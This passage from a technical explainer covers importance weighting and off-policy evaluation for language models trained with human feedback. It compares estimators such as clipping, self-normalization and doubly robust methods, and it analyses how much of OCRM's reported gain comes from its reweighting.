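The weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. Suppose that at every token the old policy chooses between two options with equal probability, and the new policy gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and the average squared ratio is 1.01. If the choices are independent, the average squared weight of a response of n tokens is 1.01ⁿ. At 300 tokens this is about 20, and the effective fraction of the data is 5%. At 600 tokens it is about 390, and the effective fraction is only 0.26%.

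*VESPO* (2026), which proposes a method for training language models on responses from earlier checkpoints, likewise concludes that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with response length. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the curse of the horizon, a name that *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) traces to 2018 work by Liu and colleagues. Limiting the weights, for example by clipping them, reduces the variance but biases the estimate.

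KL divergence gives a more general way to predict the damage. The log weight is a sum over many tokens, so it is often reasonable to treat it as normally distributed. Let its variance be s². The average weight under the old policy must be 1, which forces the average log weight to be −s²/2 over the old policy's responses and +s²/2 over the new policy's. The second of these is the KL divergence by definition, so s² = 2 KL. The average squared weight of a normally distributed log weight with this mean is exp(s²), so

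effective fraction for single responses = exp(−2 KL)

effective fraction for pairs = exp(−4 KL)

The exponent doubles for pairs because two independent log weights add. The table applies the formulas to 10,000 judgments of responses 300 tokens long.

| KL per response (nats) | KL per token | Worth of 10,000 single judgments | Worth of 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 8,187 | 6,703 |
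| 0.5 | 0.0017 | 3,679 | 1,353 |
| 1 | 0.0033 | 1,353 | 183 |
| 2 | 0.0067 | 183 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 25 | less than 1 |

A lemma in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states that the KL divergence of a response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A shift of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 3 nats over 300 tokens, which makes the company's 10,000 pairs useless for this purpose. Over a 10-token answer, the same shift adds up to only 0.1 nats, and the pairs keep two thirds of their value.

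A shift of 0.01 nats per token is also hard to notice, partly because training changes tokens unevenly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, compared the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens of mathematical text before and after training. The 10% of tokens that changed most accounted for 70% of the total change, and the top 5% accounted for half. Almost all of the change was at positions where the model's prediction of the next token had been uncertain. At most positions in a response, the two versions of the model may give practically identical probabilities.

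The formulas depend on the shape of the distribution as well as on the KL divergence, as best-of-n sampling shows. A new policy that keeps the best of 16 responses from the old one has a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats from it. The normal formula would give an effective fraction of 2.5% for single judgments and make the 10,000 pairs worth about 6. But this policy can't make any response more than 16 times as likely as before, so no weight exceeds 16. The true effective fraction is 12%, and the 10,000 pairs are worth about 150. Policies trained by reinforcement learning have no such limit on their weights.

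The company can estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from version 3 and averaging their log weights. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this average is noisy and can be negative, even though the true divergence is never negative. They replace the log ratio of each sampled token with the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. This estimate is still unbiased, and its variance is never higher than the simple average's.

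### How many judgments are enough

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) samples. With many fewer, even the average of the weights, which should be 1, is likely to come out too low. The theorem requires common support, and it requires the log weight of the new policy's responses to stay close to its average, which is the KL divergence. If the log weight typically varies by s nats around that average, a sample somewhat larger than exp(KL + s) is enough and one somewhat smaller than exp(KL − s) is too small.

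This requirement is milder than the variance suggests. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, translated into text, a response consists of 100 two-way choices, and the old policy takes the first option 50% of the time while the new policy takes it 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the theorem requires about 3,700 samples, while a calculation based on the variance gives 2.8 million. Most of the variance comes from huge weights so rare that a typical dataset contains none of them, so Chatterjee and Diaconis consider variance a poor measure of accuracy here. But researchers have not settled on one criterion. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) bases the required sample size on the average squared weight, which also determines the variance. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) covers the case where the average squared weight is infinite,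 and finds that accuracy then requires about exp(KL) samples.

This rough estimate has a wide margin of error. In the example with 100 choices, s is 3.9 nats, so the number of pairs needed could be about 50 times higher or lower. At small divergences, the uncertainty is nearly as large as the divergence itself. With normal log weights, a policy 2 nats away per response has a divergence of 4 nats per pair, which gives an estimate of exp(4), or about 55 pairs. But s is then 2.8 nats, and allowing for twice that raises the requirement to about 16,000 pairs, more than the company has. For divergences of a few nats, the table above is a better guide.

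Beh and colleagues have since shown that, as the two distributions move apart and the sample grows, the estimate converges if and only if the weights of the new policy's own samples become negligible compared with the sample size n. With normal log weights, a sample of exp(KL) is not enough, because n has to exceed exp(KL) by a factor that outgrows the typical fluctuation. If the company's version 3 is 3 nats away per response, about 18% of the pairs it would produce have weights above 10,000. A single old pair with such a weight would exceed the total weight that the whole dataset should have.

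### How far training moves a model

Published figures for RLHF are mostly far above the few nats at which reweighting still works. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) reports that the divergence from the starting policy was typically below 100 nats. The penalty on divergence was so small that the team thought it might be unnecessary. The reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. At 20 nats, well inside the team's range, reweighting needs about 500 million single judgments (exp(KL)), or the square of that number for pairs.

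A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer, and a light update may move it very little. But version 3 may also differ from version 1 in its base model or system prompt, and either change alone can make the weights too extreme. When Landesberg and Narayan changed only the system prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, the effective sample size dropped to 0.6%, or about 30 of the 4,961 responses. With the larger Llama 3.1 405B as the new policy, it was 0.7%. Their labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, but that doesn't affect the effective sample size. Some of the loss must come from the unreliable probabilities that spoiled the repeat run of the same model, and they could not separate this from the effect of changing the policy. They still see a use for reweighting when outputs are short or the new policy is nearly a copy of the old one.

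## Estimators with lower variance, and the bias they accept

Statisticians have several ways to limit the effect of extreme weights, such as the 10 on response C. All of them reduce variance, but some estimate a different quantity from the new policy's value, and collecting more data does not correct the difference. In the example with responses A, B and C, the old policy's approval rate is 47.5% and the new policy's is 71%, so we can check each method's estimate against 71%.

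### Clipping

Clipping puts a ceiling M on the weights:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ min(w(xᵢ, yᵢ), M) rᵢ

With a ceiling of 5, C's weight falls from 10 to 5 and the estimate averages 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.05 × 5 × 0.9 = 0.485. The bias is the approval that the ceiling cuts off, here 0.05 × (10 − 5) × 0.9 = 0.225. This bias is always downward when judgments are scored from 0 to 1. With a ceiling of 2, the estimate averages 0.35, so the better policy appears worse than the old one.

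Whether this is a good trade depends on how much data there is. With 20 judgments, a ceiling of 5 cuts the standard error from 0.46 to 0.24, and the typical error, which includes bias, falls from 0.46 to 0.33. With 10,000 judgments, the standard error falls only from 0.021 to 0.011, while the ceiling adds a bias of 0.225. In this example, the two methods have the same typical error at about 60 judgments. A company that clips should therefore raise the ceiling as it collects more data, because with a fixed ceiling the estimate settles on the wrong value.

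### Self-normalization

Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V̂ = Σ w(xᵢ, yᵢ) rᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ, yᵢ)

*Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bias disappears as data accumulates because the average weight approaches 1. The estimate is a weighted average of the judgments, so like them it can't exceed 1.

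With 20 judgments, the self-normalized estimate averages about 0.52 when C is missing, 0.71 when C appears once and 0.78 when it appears twice, compared with 0.27, 0.71 and 1.15 for the unnormalized estimate. Over many such datasets, the self-normalized estimate averages about 0.66, a bias of −0.05. With 10,000 judgments, the bias is about −0.0001 and the standard error is 0.009, so the old judgments are as informative as about 2,800 fresh ones instead of 490.

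The figure of 0.52 is the approval rate of A and B alone, weighted by how often the new policy produces each. In effect, the method assumes that responses missing from the data are as good as the ones present. When responses are long, a single record may hold nearly all the weight, so the estimate is close to that record's label, 0 or 1.

The weights should average 1 for every prompt, but normalizing separately for each prompt doesn't help if the company has only one judgment per prompt. Each weight is then divided by itself and becomes 1, so the estimate is just the old policy's approval rate. Spear's team instead normalizes over similar prompts. In tests on ten classification datasets recast as decision problems, this mostly beat ordinary self-normalization when the old policy's probabilities had to be estimated. It made no significant difference when they were known, and did worse when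 rewards were continuous.

Clipping and self-normalization can also be combined. With a ceiling of 5, the self-normalized estimate settles at 0.65, much closer to the truth than 0.485. *DARE* (2026), a method for training models on mathematics problems, uses this combination on up to eight stored attempts by earlier versions of the model to estimate how hard each problem is for the current version. If the effective sample size for a problem is too low, DARE uses a prediction based on the problem's text instead. A threshold of 3 for the effective sample size gave the lowest average error, 0.189, and kept the weighted estimate for 88.7% of problems.

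### Flattened, relative and length-averaged weights

Flattening raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the weights 0.29, 1.2 and 10 become 0.53, 1.10 and 3.16. After self-normalization the estimate settles at 0.57, however much data the company collects. The reason is that

π₀ · (π / π₀)^α = π^α · π₀^(1−α)

so the flattened weights describe a policy partway between the two, which gives A 46% of the time, B 34% and C 20%. The variance falls sharply. If the log weights are normally distributed, the effective fraction rises from exp(−2 KL) to exp(−2α² KL). At a divergence of 2 nats and α = 0.5, 10,000 single judgments are worth 3,679 instead of 183. But they now measure a compromise policy that nobody plans to release. Flattening is easier to justify for retraining a reward model, where the weights only decide which errors matter most.

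Relative weights compare the new policy with a mixture of the two policies:

w_β = π / (β π + (1 − β) π₀)

No weight can exceed 1/β. With β = 0.5, the weights become 0.44, 1.09 and 1.82, and the self-normalized estimate converges to 0.55. These weights would be correct if half the judged responses had come from version 3. Using them on version 1's responses alone again evaluates an intermediate policy, whose probabilities are proportional to a harmonic mean of π and π₀.

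Length-averaging takes the nth root of the weight of a response with n tokens, which gives the geometric mean of its token ratios. This is an extreme form of flattening, with α = 1/n. For a 300-token response, a weight of 10 becomes 1.008. If A, B and C are all that long, the estimate settles at 0.475, the old policy's approval rate. The method also treats responses of different lengths unequally, since the same weight of 10 becomes 1.58 for a five-token response.

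The table compares the methods in the example. The last five rows divide by the sum of the weights.

| Method | Weights of A, B and C | Estimate with unlimited data (truth: 0.71) | Standard error with 10,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 0.29, 1.2, 10 | 0.71 | 0.021 |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.29, 1.2, 5 | 0.485 | 0.011 |
| Self-normalized | 0.29, 1.2, 10 | 0.71 | 0.009 |
| Clipped at 5, self-normalized | 0.29, 1.2, 5 | 0.65 | 0.007 |
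| Flattened, α = 0.5 | 0.53, 1.10, 3.16 | 0.57 | 0.006 |
| Relative, β = 0.5 | 0.44, 1.09, 1.82 | 0.55 | 0.006 |
| Length-averaged, 300 tokens | 0.996, 1.001, 1.008 | 0.475 | 0.005 |

Among the modified methods, self-normalization still estimates the new policy's value. Clipping does so only if the cap on the weights rises with the amount of data. Flattened, relative and length-averaged weights do not estimate that value, and their small standard errors make the results look more accurate than they are.

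If people give feedback at every step, per-token ratios can lower the variance without changing the target. The reward for step t is then weighted only by the product of the ratios up to step t, so later steps add no noise. A rating of a finished response depends on every token, so it must be weighted by the full product. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) try to avoid the full product by splitting each final rating into estimated rewards for the individual steps, which must add up to the rating. If the split is wrong, the estimate can be biased. They tested the method on brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, a tutoring system and a simulated question-answering task, but not on preferences between texts.

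Reinforcement learning algorithms often go further and use only the ratio for the current token. That ratio corrects for the choice of one token but not for how the policy has changed the text before it. It can be useful for updating a model, but it doesn't estimate the model's value.

### The direct method

The direct method averages the old reward model's scores r̂ over m responses sampled from version 3:

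V̂_DM = (1/m) Σ r̂(xⱼ, yⱼ)

With enough samples, what remains is the reward model's average error on version 3's responses:

bias = Σ π(y | x) [r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)]

Suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C 0.5 instead of 0.9 because it was trained on few examples of C. The direct method then estimates 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.25 = 0.51. Generating more responses from version 3 would not correct this error.

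Only the reward model's average error matters here, so its ranking accuracy does not reliably show how accurate the estimate is. A model that ranks every pair correctly but scores everything 0.1 too high makes the estimate 0.1 too high, while one with many errors in both directions may get the average nearly right.

### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the old judgments to correct it:

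V̂_DR = V̂_DM + (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ, yᵢ) [rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ)]

The bracketed term is the reward model's error on an old response, and the weight makes the old responses representative of version 3's. In the example, the errors on A and B average zero, which leaves a correction of 0.05 × 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.20. Adding this to 0.51 gives the correct value, 0.71.

To see why either ingredient is enough, let ŵ be the weights the company actually uses, which may be wrong. For one prompt, the estimator's expected value is

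Σ π r̂ + Σ π₀ ŵ (r − r̂)

The true value is Σ π r. Since π = π₀ w, subtracting it leaves

bias = Σ π₀ (ŵ − w)(r − r̂)

Each term is an error in the weight multiplied by an error in the reward model. If either the weights or the reward model is exact, every term is zero, no matter how bad the other is. Bhargava and colleagues prove this for ranked lists. Small errors in both also have little effect, because two errors of 0.1 multiply to 0.01.

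A large error in a weight can make the corrected estimate worse than the direct method's. If the company clips C's weight at 5, the correction is only 0.10 and the estimate is 0.61, still better than the direct method's 0.51. But if recomputed probabilities make C's weight three times too large, the correction is 0.60 and the estimate is 1.11, which is off by 0.40, twice the direct method's error. Weights can be this wrong in practice, since the repeat run of an unchanged Llama model described earlier implied typical errors of more than a factor of three.

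The estimator can also be wrong when the weights are exact, if the old policy hardly ever produced the relevant responses. If the 20 judgments include no C, the correction averages zero and the estimate stays at 0.51. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) demonstrate this in *OTROPE* with a simulation that uses exact weights and 1,000 labeled records. At one of their larger shifts between policies, the average weight, which should be 1, was below 0.0006 in 95% of the simulated datasets. The doubly robust estimator was then as wrong as the direct method it was meant to correct. In the rare cases when a large weight does appear, the estimator overcorrects.

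The gain in precision depends on the reward model. In the example with 10,000 judgments, the standard error is 0.007 with a perfect reward model and 0.011 with the one that misjudges C. With self-normalization, which needs no reward model, it is 0.009. In large samples, self-normalization is as precise as a doubly robust estimator whose reward model gives every response the same score, equal to the new policy's value. For a doubly robust estimator to be more precise than that, its reward model has to predict which responses people like more, and a bad reward model can make it less precise.

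Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the estimator to preference pairs. They estimate how often people would prefer the new policy's response to the old policy's. Let ĝ(a, b) be the predicted probability that a beats b, and let Z be 1 if the judge preferred a and 0 otherwise. Each old pair contributes

½ [ĝ(y, a) + ĝ(y, b)], averaged over new responses y, + ½ [w(a) − w(b)] [Z − ĝ(a, b)]

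The first part compares fresh responses with both stored ones. The correction uses the difference between the two weights, not their product.

They tested the estimator on generated film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. The new policy's true win rate was 68.1%. To make the preference model wrong, they replaced its predictions with random numbers. To make the old policy's probabilities wrong, they used those of a model before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the error fell substantially as data accumulated if at least one of the two was right. If both were wrong, the error was much larger and barely fell beyond 800 pairs. This confirms the theory, but the theory assumes that the weights are bounded. Because the test used short reviews from closely related models, it does not show how accurate the estimator is when the weights are large.

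The evidence on doubly robust estimators is less favorable in harder cases. Landesberg and Narayan compared estimators on open-ended chat, with GPT-5 as the judge, and found that the doubly robust ones ranked policies no better than the direct method.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates the value of best-of-N sampling from stored answers to school mathematics problems. With N = 1, the effective sample size was 3,973 prompts. It was only about 25 when N reached 256, and doubling N again cut it to about 10. Extending the range of N from 256 to 512 roughly doubled the measured harm from choosing a policy with the doubly robust estimate, from 0.12 to 0.24 for one model and from 0.14 to 0.33 for another. The harm from choosing with plain weighting stayed at or near zero. The direct method's confidence intervals never contained the true value in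 tests with two separately trained reward functions.

### Evaluation from ranked lists

Bhargava and colleagues appear to have been the first to directly study off-policy evaluation for preferences between language model responses. In their setting, the old policy produces a list of K responses from a pool of L, and a person ranks the list. As before, a policy's value is how often its first response is the person's favorite.

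Plain importance weighting treats each ordering of the same responses as a different event. The person's favorite presumably doesn't depend on the order in which the policy listed the responses, so the order adds only noise. Their set estimator removes it:

V̂_set = (1/n) Σ [ν(Sᵢ) / ν₀(Sᵢ)] · π(aᵢ* | Sᵢ)

Here ν(S) and ν₀(S) are the probabilities that the new and old policies produce the set S in any order, and π(a* | S) is the new policy's probability of putting the person's favorite first. The weight of a set is an average of the weights of its orderings, so it is less extreme than the largest of them.

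In the example, with lists of two, B followed by C has a weight of 12.9 and C followed by B has 22.8, while the set of B and C has 17.2. Weighting sets instead of ordered lists lowers the average squared weight only from 10.9 to 9.6. With lists of three, every list contains all the possible responses, so both policies always produce the same set and its weight is 1, while the average squared weight of the ordered lists is still 10.9. The set estimator therefore helps most when lists include much of the pool.

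The formula for π(a* | S) needs a small correction. Bhargava's team divides the new policy's probability of a* by its total probability for the set S. For C in the set of A and C, this gives 0.5/0.7, or 71%. But under the team's rule for drawing lists, the new policy would put C first in 62% of the lists containing A and C. The two calculations are guaranteed to agree only when the list contains the whole pool. For shorter lists, the estimator is unbiased only if it uses the probability implied by the drawing rule.

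In their synthetic study, the pool had seven responses, and a formula generated the preferences. They averaged the results over 50 runs, each with five new policies, and by default used 3,000 lists of two. When the reward model had the right form, the doubly robust set estimator had the smallest error in estimating policy values, followed by the ordinary doubly robust estimator. When they added noise to the reward model's inputs, the direct method became less accurate than the weighted estimators, while the doubly robust estimators lost less accuracy. The doubly robust set estimator was always among the best at ranking policies.

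The second study was the Nectar test described earlier, in which the new policy moved in steps from Phi-3 to Llama 3. The set estimator had the smallest error for lists longer than two, followed by the two doubly robust estimators, which were almost identical. The direct method did well for pairs. Bhargava and colleagues explain that the two best responses to most prompts were about equally likely to be preferred, so a constant guess of 0.5 was already accurate and weights only added noise.

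These results provide little evidence about free text. Nectar's responses came from various popular models, and the study rescaled Phi-3's and Llama 3's probabilities so that each model's probabilities for the seven responses to a prompt added up to 1. Suppose Llama 3 is a thousand times less likely than Phi-3 to write each of the seven responses. The true weights are all 0.001, which indicates that the data contains almost nothing Llama 3 would write. After rescaling, the weights are all 1, as they would be if Llama 3 had written the data itself.

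The set estimator's advantage also depends on the small pool. Two long responses sampled independently have the same joint probability in either order, so the set and the list have equal weights and the set estimator doesn't reduce variance.

The measure of value is also uninformative if a policy draws its two responses independently. Either response is then equally likely to come first, so the first is the person's favorite half the time, however good the policy is. The measure is useful only if the policy ranks its responses in some meaningful way. A company that wants to know whether people would prefer version 3 to version 1 should estimate that win rate directly. Neither study used human labels; one took its labels from a formula and the other from GPT-4.

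### Pooling similar responses

Later estimators for text try to overcome poor coverage by treating similar responses as partly interchangeable. If version 1 never wrote a particular sentence but often wrote close paraphrases of it, judgments of the paraphrases should help predict how people would judge the sentence.

Suppose B and C in the example are similar enough to pool. The old policy produces one of them 30% of the time and the new policy 80% of the time, so both get a weight of 2.67 instead of 1.2 for B and 10 for C. The standard error with 10,000 judgments falls from 0.021 to 0.010. But the estimate converges to 0.60, which is too low, because most of the pooled judgments are of B, while the new policy produces C more often than B and people like C more. Pooling causes no bias if people like the pooled responses equally or if both policies produce them in the same proportions.

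*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) replaces hard groups with a kernel, which gives more weight to sentences closer to the one observed. The old policy then only has to produce similar sentences, not identical ones. A setting called the bandwidth controls how much weight less similar sentences get. A wider bandwidth lowers the variance but raises the bias.

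They used the method to learn which of 1,000 prompts to give a fixed language model for each user. In a synthetic test, the method did better with 500 records than the alternatives did with 8,000. In a test where a language model wrote personalized film descriptions, the method improved the reward about five times as much as the alternatives on average, but the users were simulated by a model trained on film ratings. Changes in the choice among 1,000 prompts are also far easier to correct for than changes in the language model itself. Pooling does not necessarily remove extreme weights. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) used a similar method for comparison and still clipped its weights at 200.

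Xiang's team evaluates free text without using token probabilities. Their estimator, OTROPE, has the same structure as the doubly robust one, but sets the weights by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It uses a technique called optimal transport to choose the weights that match the old responses to the new ones with the smallest total distance between embeddings. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so no correction can exceed the reward model's largest error on an old response.

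This method has been tested with human labels from Chatbot Arena, a dataset of people's choices between chatbots' answers. The old policy was Koala-13B, an early open model, and the new ones were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The task was to estimate how often people preferred each new model to a pool of four weaker ones. The estimates used 1,600 labels on Koala's answers, with the majority vote of five small language models as the reward model. The true win rates were 75.5% for GPT-4 and 60.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table gives the average absolute error.

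| Estimator | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting alone | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.130 | 0.093 |
| Reward model with unweighted correction | 0.124 | 0.108 |
| OTROPE | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge, no correction | 0.153 | 0.228 |

An error of 1 to 3 percentage points would be good enough for many decisions, and the change of model was large. But token probabilities were unavailable, so Xiang and colleagues estimated the importance weights with a classifier trained to tell old responses from new ones. Their comparison with weighting therefore does not test true importance weights.

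OTROPE's advantage was also less consistent in other tests. With 800 labels and GPT-3.5-Turbo, its error was 0.083, against 0.091 for the doubly robust estimator. When simple word counts replaced the embeddings, the doubly robust estimator had a slightly lower error for GPT-4, 0.105 against 0.114. On RewardBench 2, OTROPE had the lowest average error, but its results varied widely from run to run.

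The theory behind it requires the reward model's error to change smoothly with the embedding. This is plausible for tone or style, but less so for facts, since one wrong digit can ruin an answer while barely moving its embedding. The guaranteed error also shrinks slowly with more labels. If the embeddings effectively vary in ten dimensions, halving it takes about a thousand times as many labels.

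## Reweighting old preferences when training a reward model

The company can also use importance weights to retrain its old reward model to fit the kinds of response version 3 produces. The most direct attempt at this is Ackermann and colleagues' off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM). It needs no new judgments, and in their experiments it trained clearly better policies than ordinary RLHF did. However, the weights they used were almost equal, and most of the gain probably came from another change they made.

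### The weighted loss

An ordinary fit to the old pairs converges to θ°, not to the parameters θ* that best fit version 3's responses, no matter how many pairs there are. Statisticians call such an estimate of θ* inconsistent. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the error carries over into reinforcement learning. Each policy update relies on the reward model's scores, so the direction of the update is generally inconsistent too. Reinforcement learning may therefore not reach the best policy, even with unlimited data and training.

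Their remedy is to multiply the loss on each old pair by the pair's importance weight:

weighted loss = (1/n) Σ w(aᵢ, bᵢ) · [−log σ(r(chosenᵢ) − r(rejectedᵢ))]

The expected value of this sum is the ordinary loss on pairs from version 3, for the same reason that weighted judgments give the right average. Minimising the sum therefore leads to θ* as the data accumulates, provided that only the responses have changed, not the prompts or the judges.

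The simplified reward model described earlier can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word, while people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that. Suppose that both answers exceed 300 words in 1% of version 1's pairs and in 99% of version 3's, and that neither does in the rest. The longer answer won in 99% of the old pairs, so a reward model fitted to them without weights learns to add points for each word and ranks almost all of version 3's pairs in the wrong order. With importance weights, each pair of long answers counts 99 times and each pair of short answers counts 1/99 times. The long pairs then make up 99% of the total weight, and the reward model learns to subtract points for each word. It ranks almost all of version 3's pairs correctly, but gets almost all of version 1's wrong. If there are 10,000 old pairs, the new fit depends almost entirely on about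 100 of them.

### The error bound

Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on how far the weighted fit can fall short. Let θ̃ be the parameters that minimise the weighted loss on n pairs, W the largest possible weight and C the largest possible loss on one pair. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_new(θ̃) − L_new(θ*) ≤ 4W·ℛₙ + W·C·√((2/n) ln(2/δ))

The term ℛₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well reward models of this kind can fit random labels. For the usual kinds of model, it shrinks towards zero as n grows, and so does the second term. If the policy does not change, the ordinary fit has the same bound with W = 1.

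Suppose the reward model's scores lie between −1 and 1, so that the loss on a pair is at most 2.13. With 10,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.058 times W. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69. The second term alone reaches that value at W = 12, so the bound can't guarantee anything better than guessing. In the example with responses A, B and C, a pair of B and C has a weight of 12, and a pair of two Cs has a weight of 100. Because the second term is proportional to W/√n, offsetting a doubling of the largest weight, W, requires four times as many pairs.

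This is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual error may be much smaller. But when a policy is trained by reinforcement learning, the weights on the old preferences have no useful upper limit, so the theorem shows that the method is right in principle but not that a company has enough data to use it. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a corrected reward model does not guarantee that RLHF finds the best policy.

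### The algorithm

In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update, because each update changes the weights. That would be far too slow, so OCRM works in rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the old pairs in the ordinary way.
2. Train the policy against it, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy.
3. Compute the weight of every old pair under the current policy, and retrain the reward model on the weighted pairs.
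4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and continue training the policy against the new reward model.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

Step 4 moves the reference because the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. If the retrained reward model is most accurate near the current policy, the penalty should be measured from there. Ackermann and colleagues also reset the optimizer and the value network, which predicts the score a response will receive, because both had adapted to the previous reward model.

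Each round of policy training after the first involves another reweighted reward model, so three rounds involve two. The weights always compare the current policy with the original one, so they grow more extreme with every round.

### Results with an AI judge

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the full importance weights on the toy problem described earlier, where responses are points in a square. Retraining restored the reward model's accuracy near the current policy. After three rounds the policy was close to optimal, whereas ordinary training stalled.

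The language-model experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and a chatbot dataset called AlpacaFarm, restricted to short exchanges. Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, took the place of human raters. It labeled 278,496 pairs of responses from each starting model and later judged the trained policies against reference responses. The response with the higher score was always labeled as preferred, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human judgments. The table gives the share of prompts on which Skywork-Reward scored the policy's response higher than the reference.

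| Task and starting model | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
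| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row is the average of three runs, each with its own starting model and labels. The standard deviations were 2.7 points for ordinary training and 2.9 and 1.7 points for OCRM, so a gain of about 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The other rows are single runs. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, is due in large part to a weak baseline, since ordinary training gave it a lower win rate than the smaller Pythia 1B. On chat, the gains were only about 3 or 4 points.

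To check that the results didn't depend on Skywork-Reward, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and judge. The win rate was 57.0% with ordinary training, 62.9% after two rounds and 70.4% after three. No people labeled or judged anything in these experiments.

On eight A100 processors, three rounds of OCRM took 653 minutes instead of 549, a modest increase of 19%. Each retraining took about 10 minutes to compute the weights and 42 minutes to train the reward model. OCRM also beat ordinary training with smaller datasets, down to 25,000 pairs, although DPO did better than both when data was scarce. The company's 10,000 pairs are fewer than the smallest dataset tested.

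### How strong the weights were

Full importance weights would have been far too extreme for these policies, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising each to the power 0.001. This alone turns a weight of e²⁰, about 500 million, into 1.02. They also used relative weights, which cap the ratio at 10 before the flattening, so no pair's final weight could exceed 1.0023.

In the example with long and short answers, an exponent of 0.001 turns the weight of 99 into 1.005. The long pairs then have 1.01% of the total weight instead of 1%, and the reward model still learns that longer is better. The theorem's guarantee for version 3 also no longer applies, because the flattened weights correspond to a policy between the two versions. If the log weights are normally distributed and version 3 is 20 nats from version 1, this intermediate policy is 0.00002 nats from version 1.

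Ackermann and colleagues defend the exponent as roughly a geometric mean of the token ratios. Their chat responses were 106 tokens long, so a pair has 212 token ratios, and taking the geometric mean is the same as using an exponent of 1/212, or 0.0047. That is almost five times the exponent they used, and it would still reduce e²⁰ to 1.10.

They also tried larger exponents on the summarization task, with two rounds of training and without the cap.

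| Exponent | A weight of e²⁰ becomes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.02 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.06 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 1.82 | 72.2% |
| Ordinary training | – | 64.4% |

Weighted training beat ordinary training at every exponent, but making the exponent 30 times larger brought no improvement. If the weights caused the gain, one would expect stronger weights to change the result consistently. Stronger weights may correct more of the bias but add as much noise. A simpler explanation is that the weights made little difference at any of these strengths.

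Ackermann and colleagues state one limitation, which is that a developer must know the old policy's probability for every response in the training data. This rules out many public datasets and old records. But when the weights are raised to the power of 0.001, a threefold error in the original weight changes the result by only 0.1%. Accurate probabilities therefore matter only if the weights are strong enough to affect training noticeably.

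### What produced the gain

OCRM changes several things besides the weights, and Ackermann and colleagues tested two of these other changes separately, with one run each on Pythia 1B. Ordinary training reached a win rate of 59.6%. Resetting the optimizer and value network raised it only to 60.0%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the first reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three.

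Moving the reference therefore accounts for 7.9 points of the 9.0-point gain after two rounds, or of the 12.1-point gain after three. The remaining 1.1 or 4.2 points may come from the retrained reward model or from chance. In the test of exponents, 0.003 did about four points worse than the values on either side of it, for no obvious reason except random variation.

Even a real difference would not show that the weights helped. The paper has no run in which the reward model is retrained on the same pairs with equal weights and everything else stays the same. Such a control matters because retraining could help by itself. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after round i is

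πᵢ₊₁ ∝ πᵢ · exp(rᵢ / β)

where rᵢ is the reward model used in that round. Substituting each round into the next gives, after m rounds,

πₘ₊₁ ∝ π₁ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / β)

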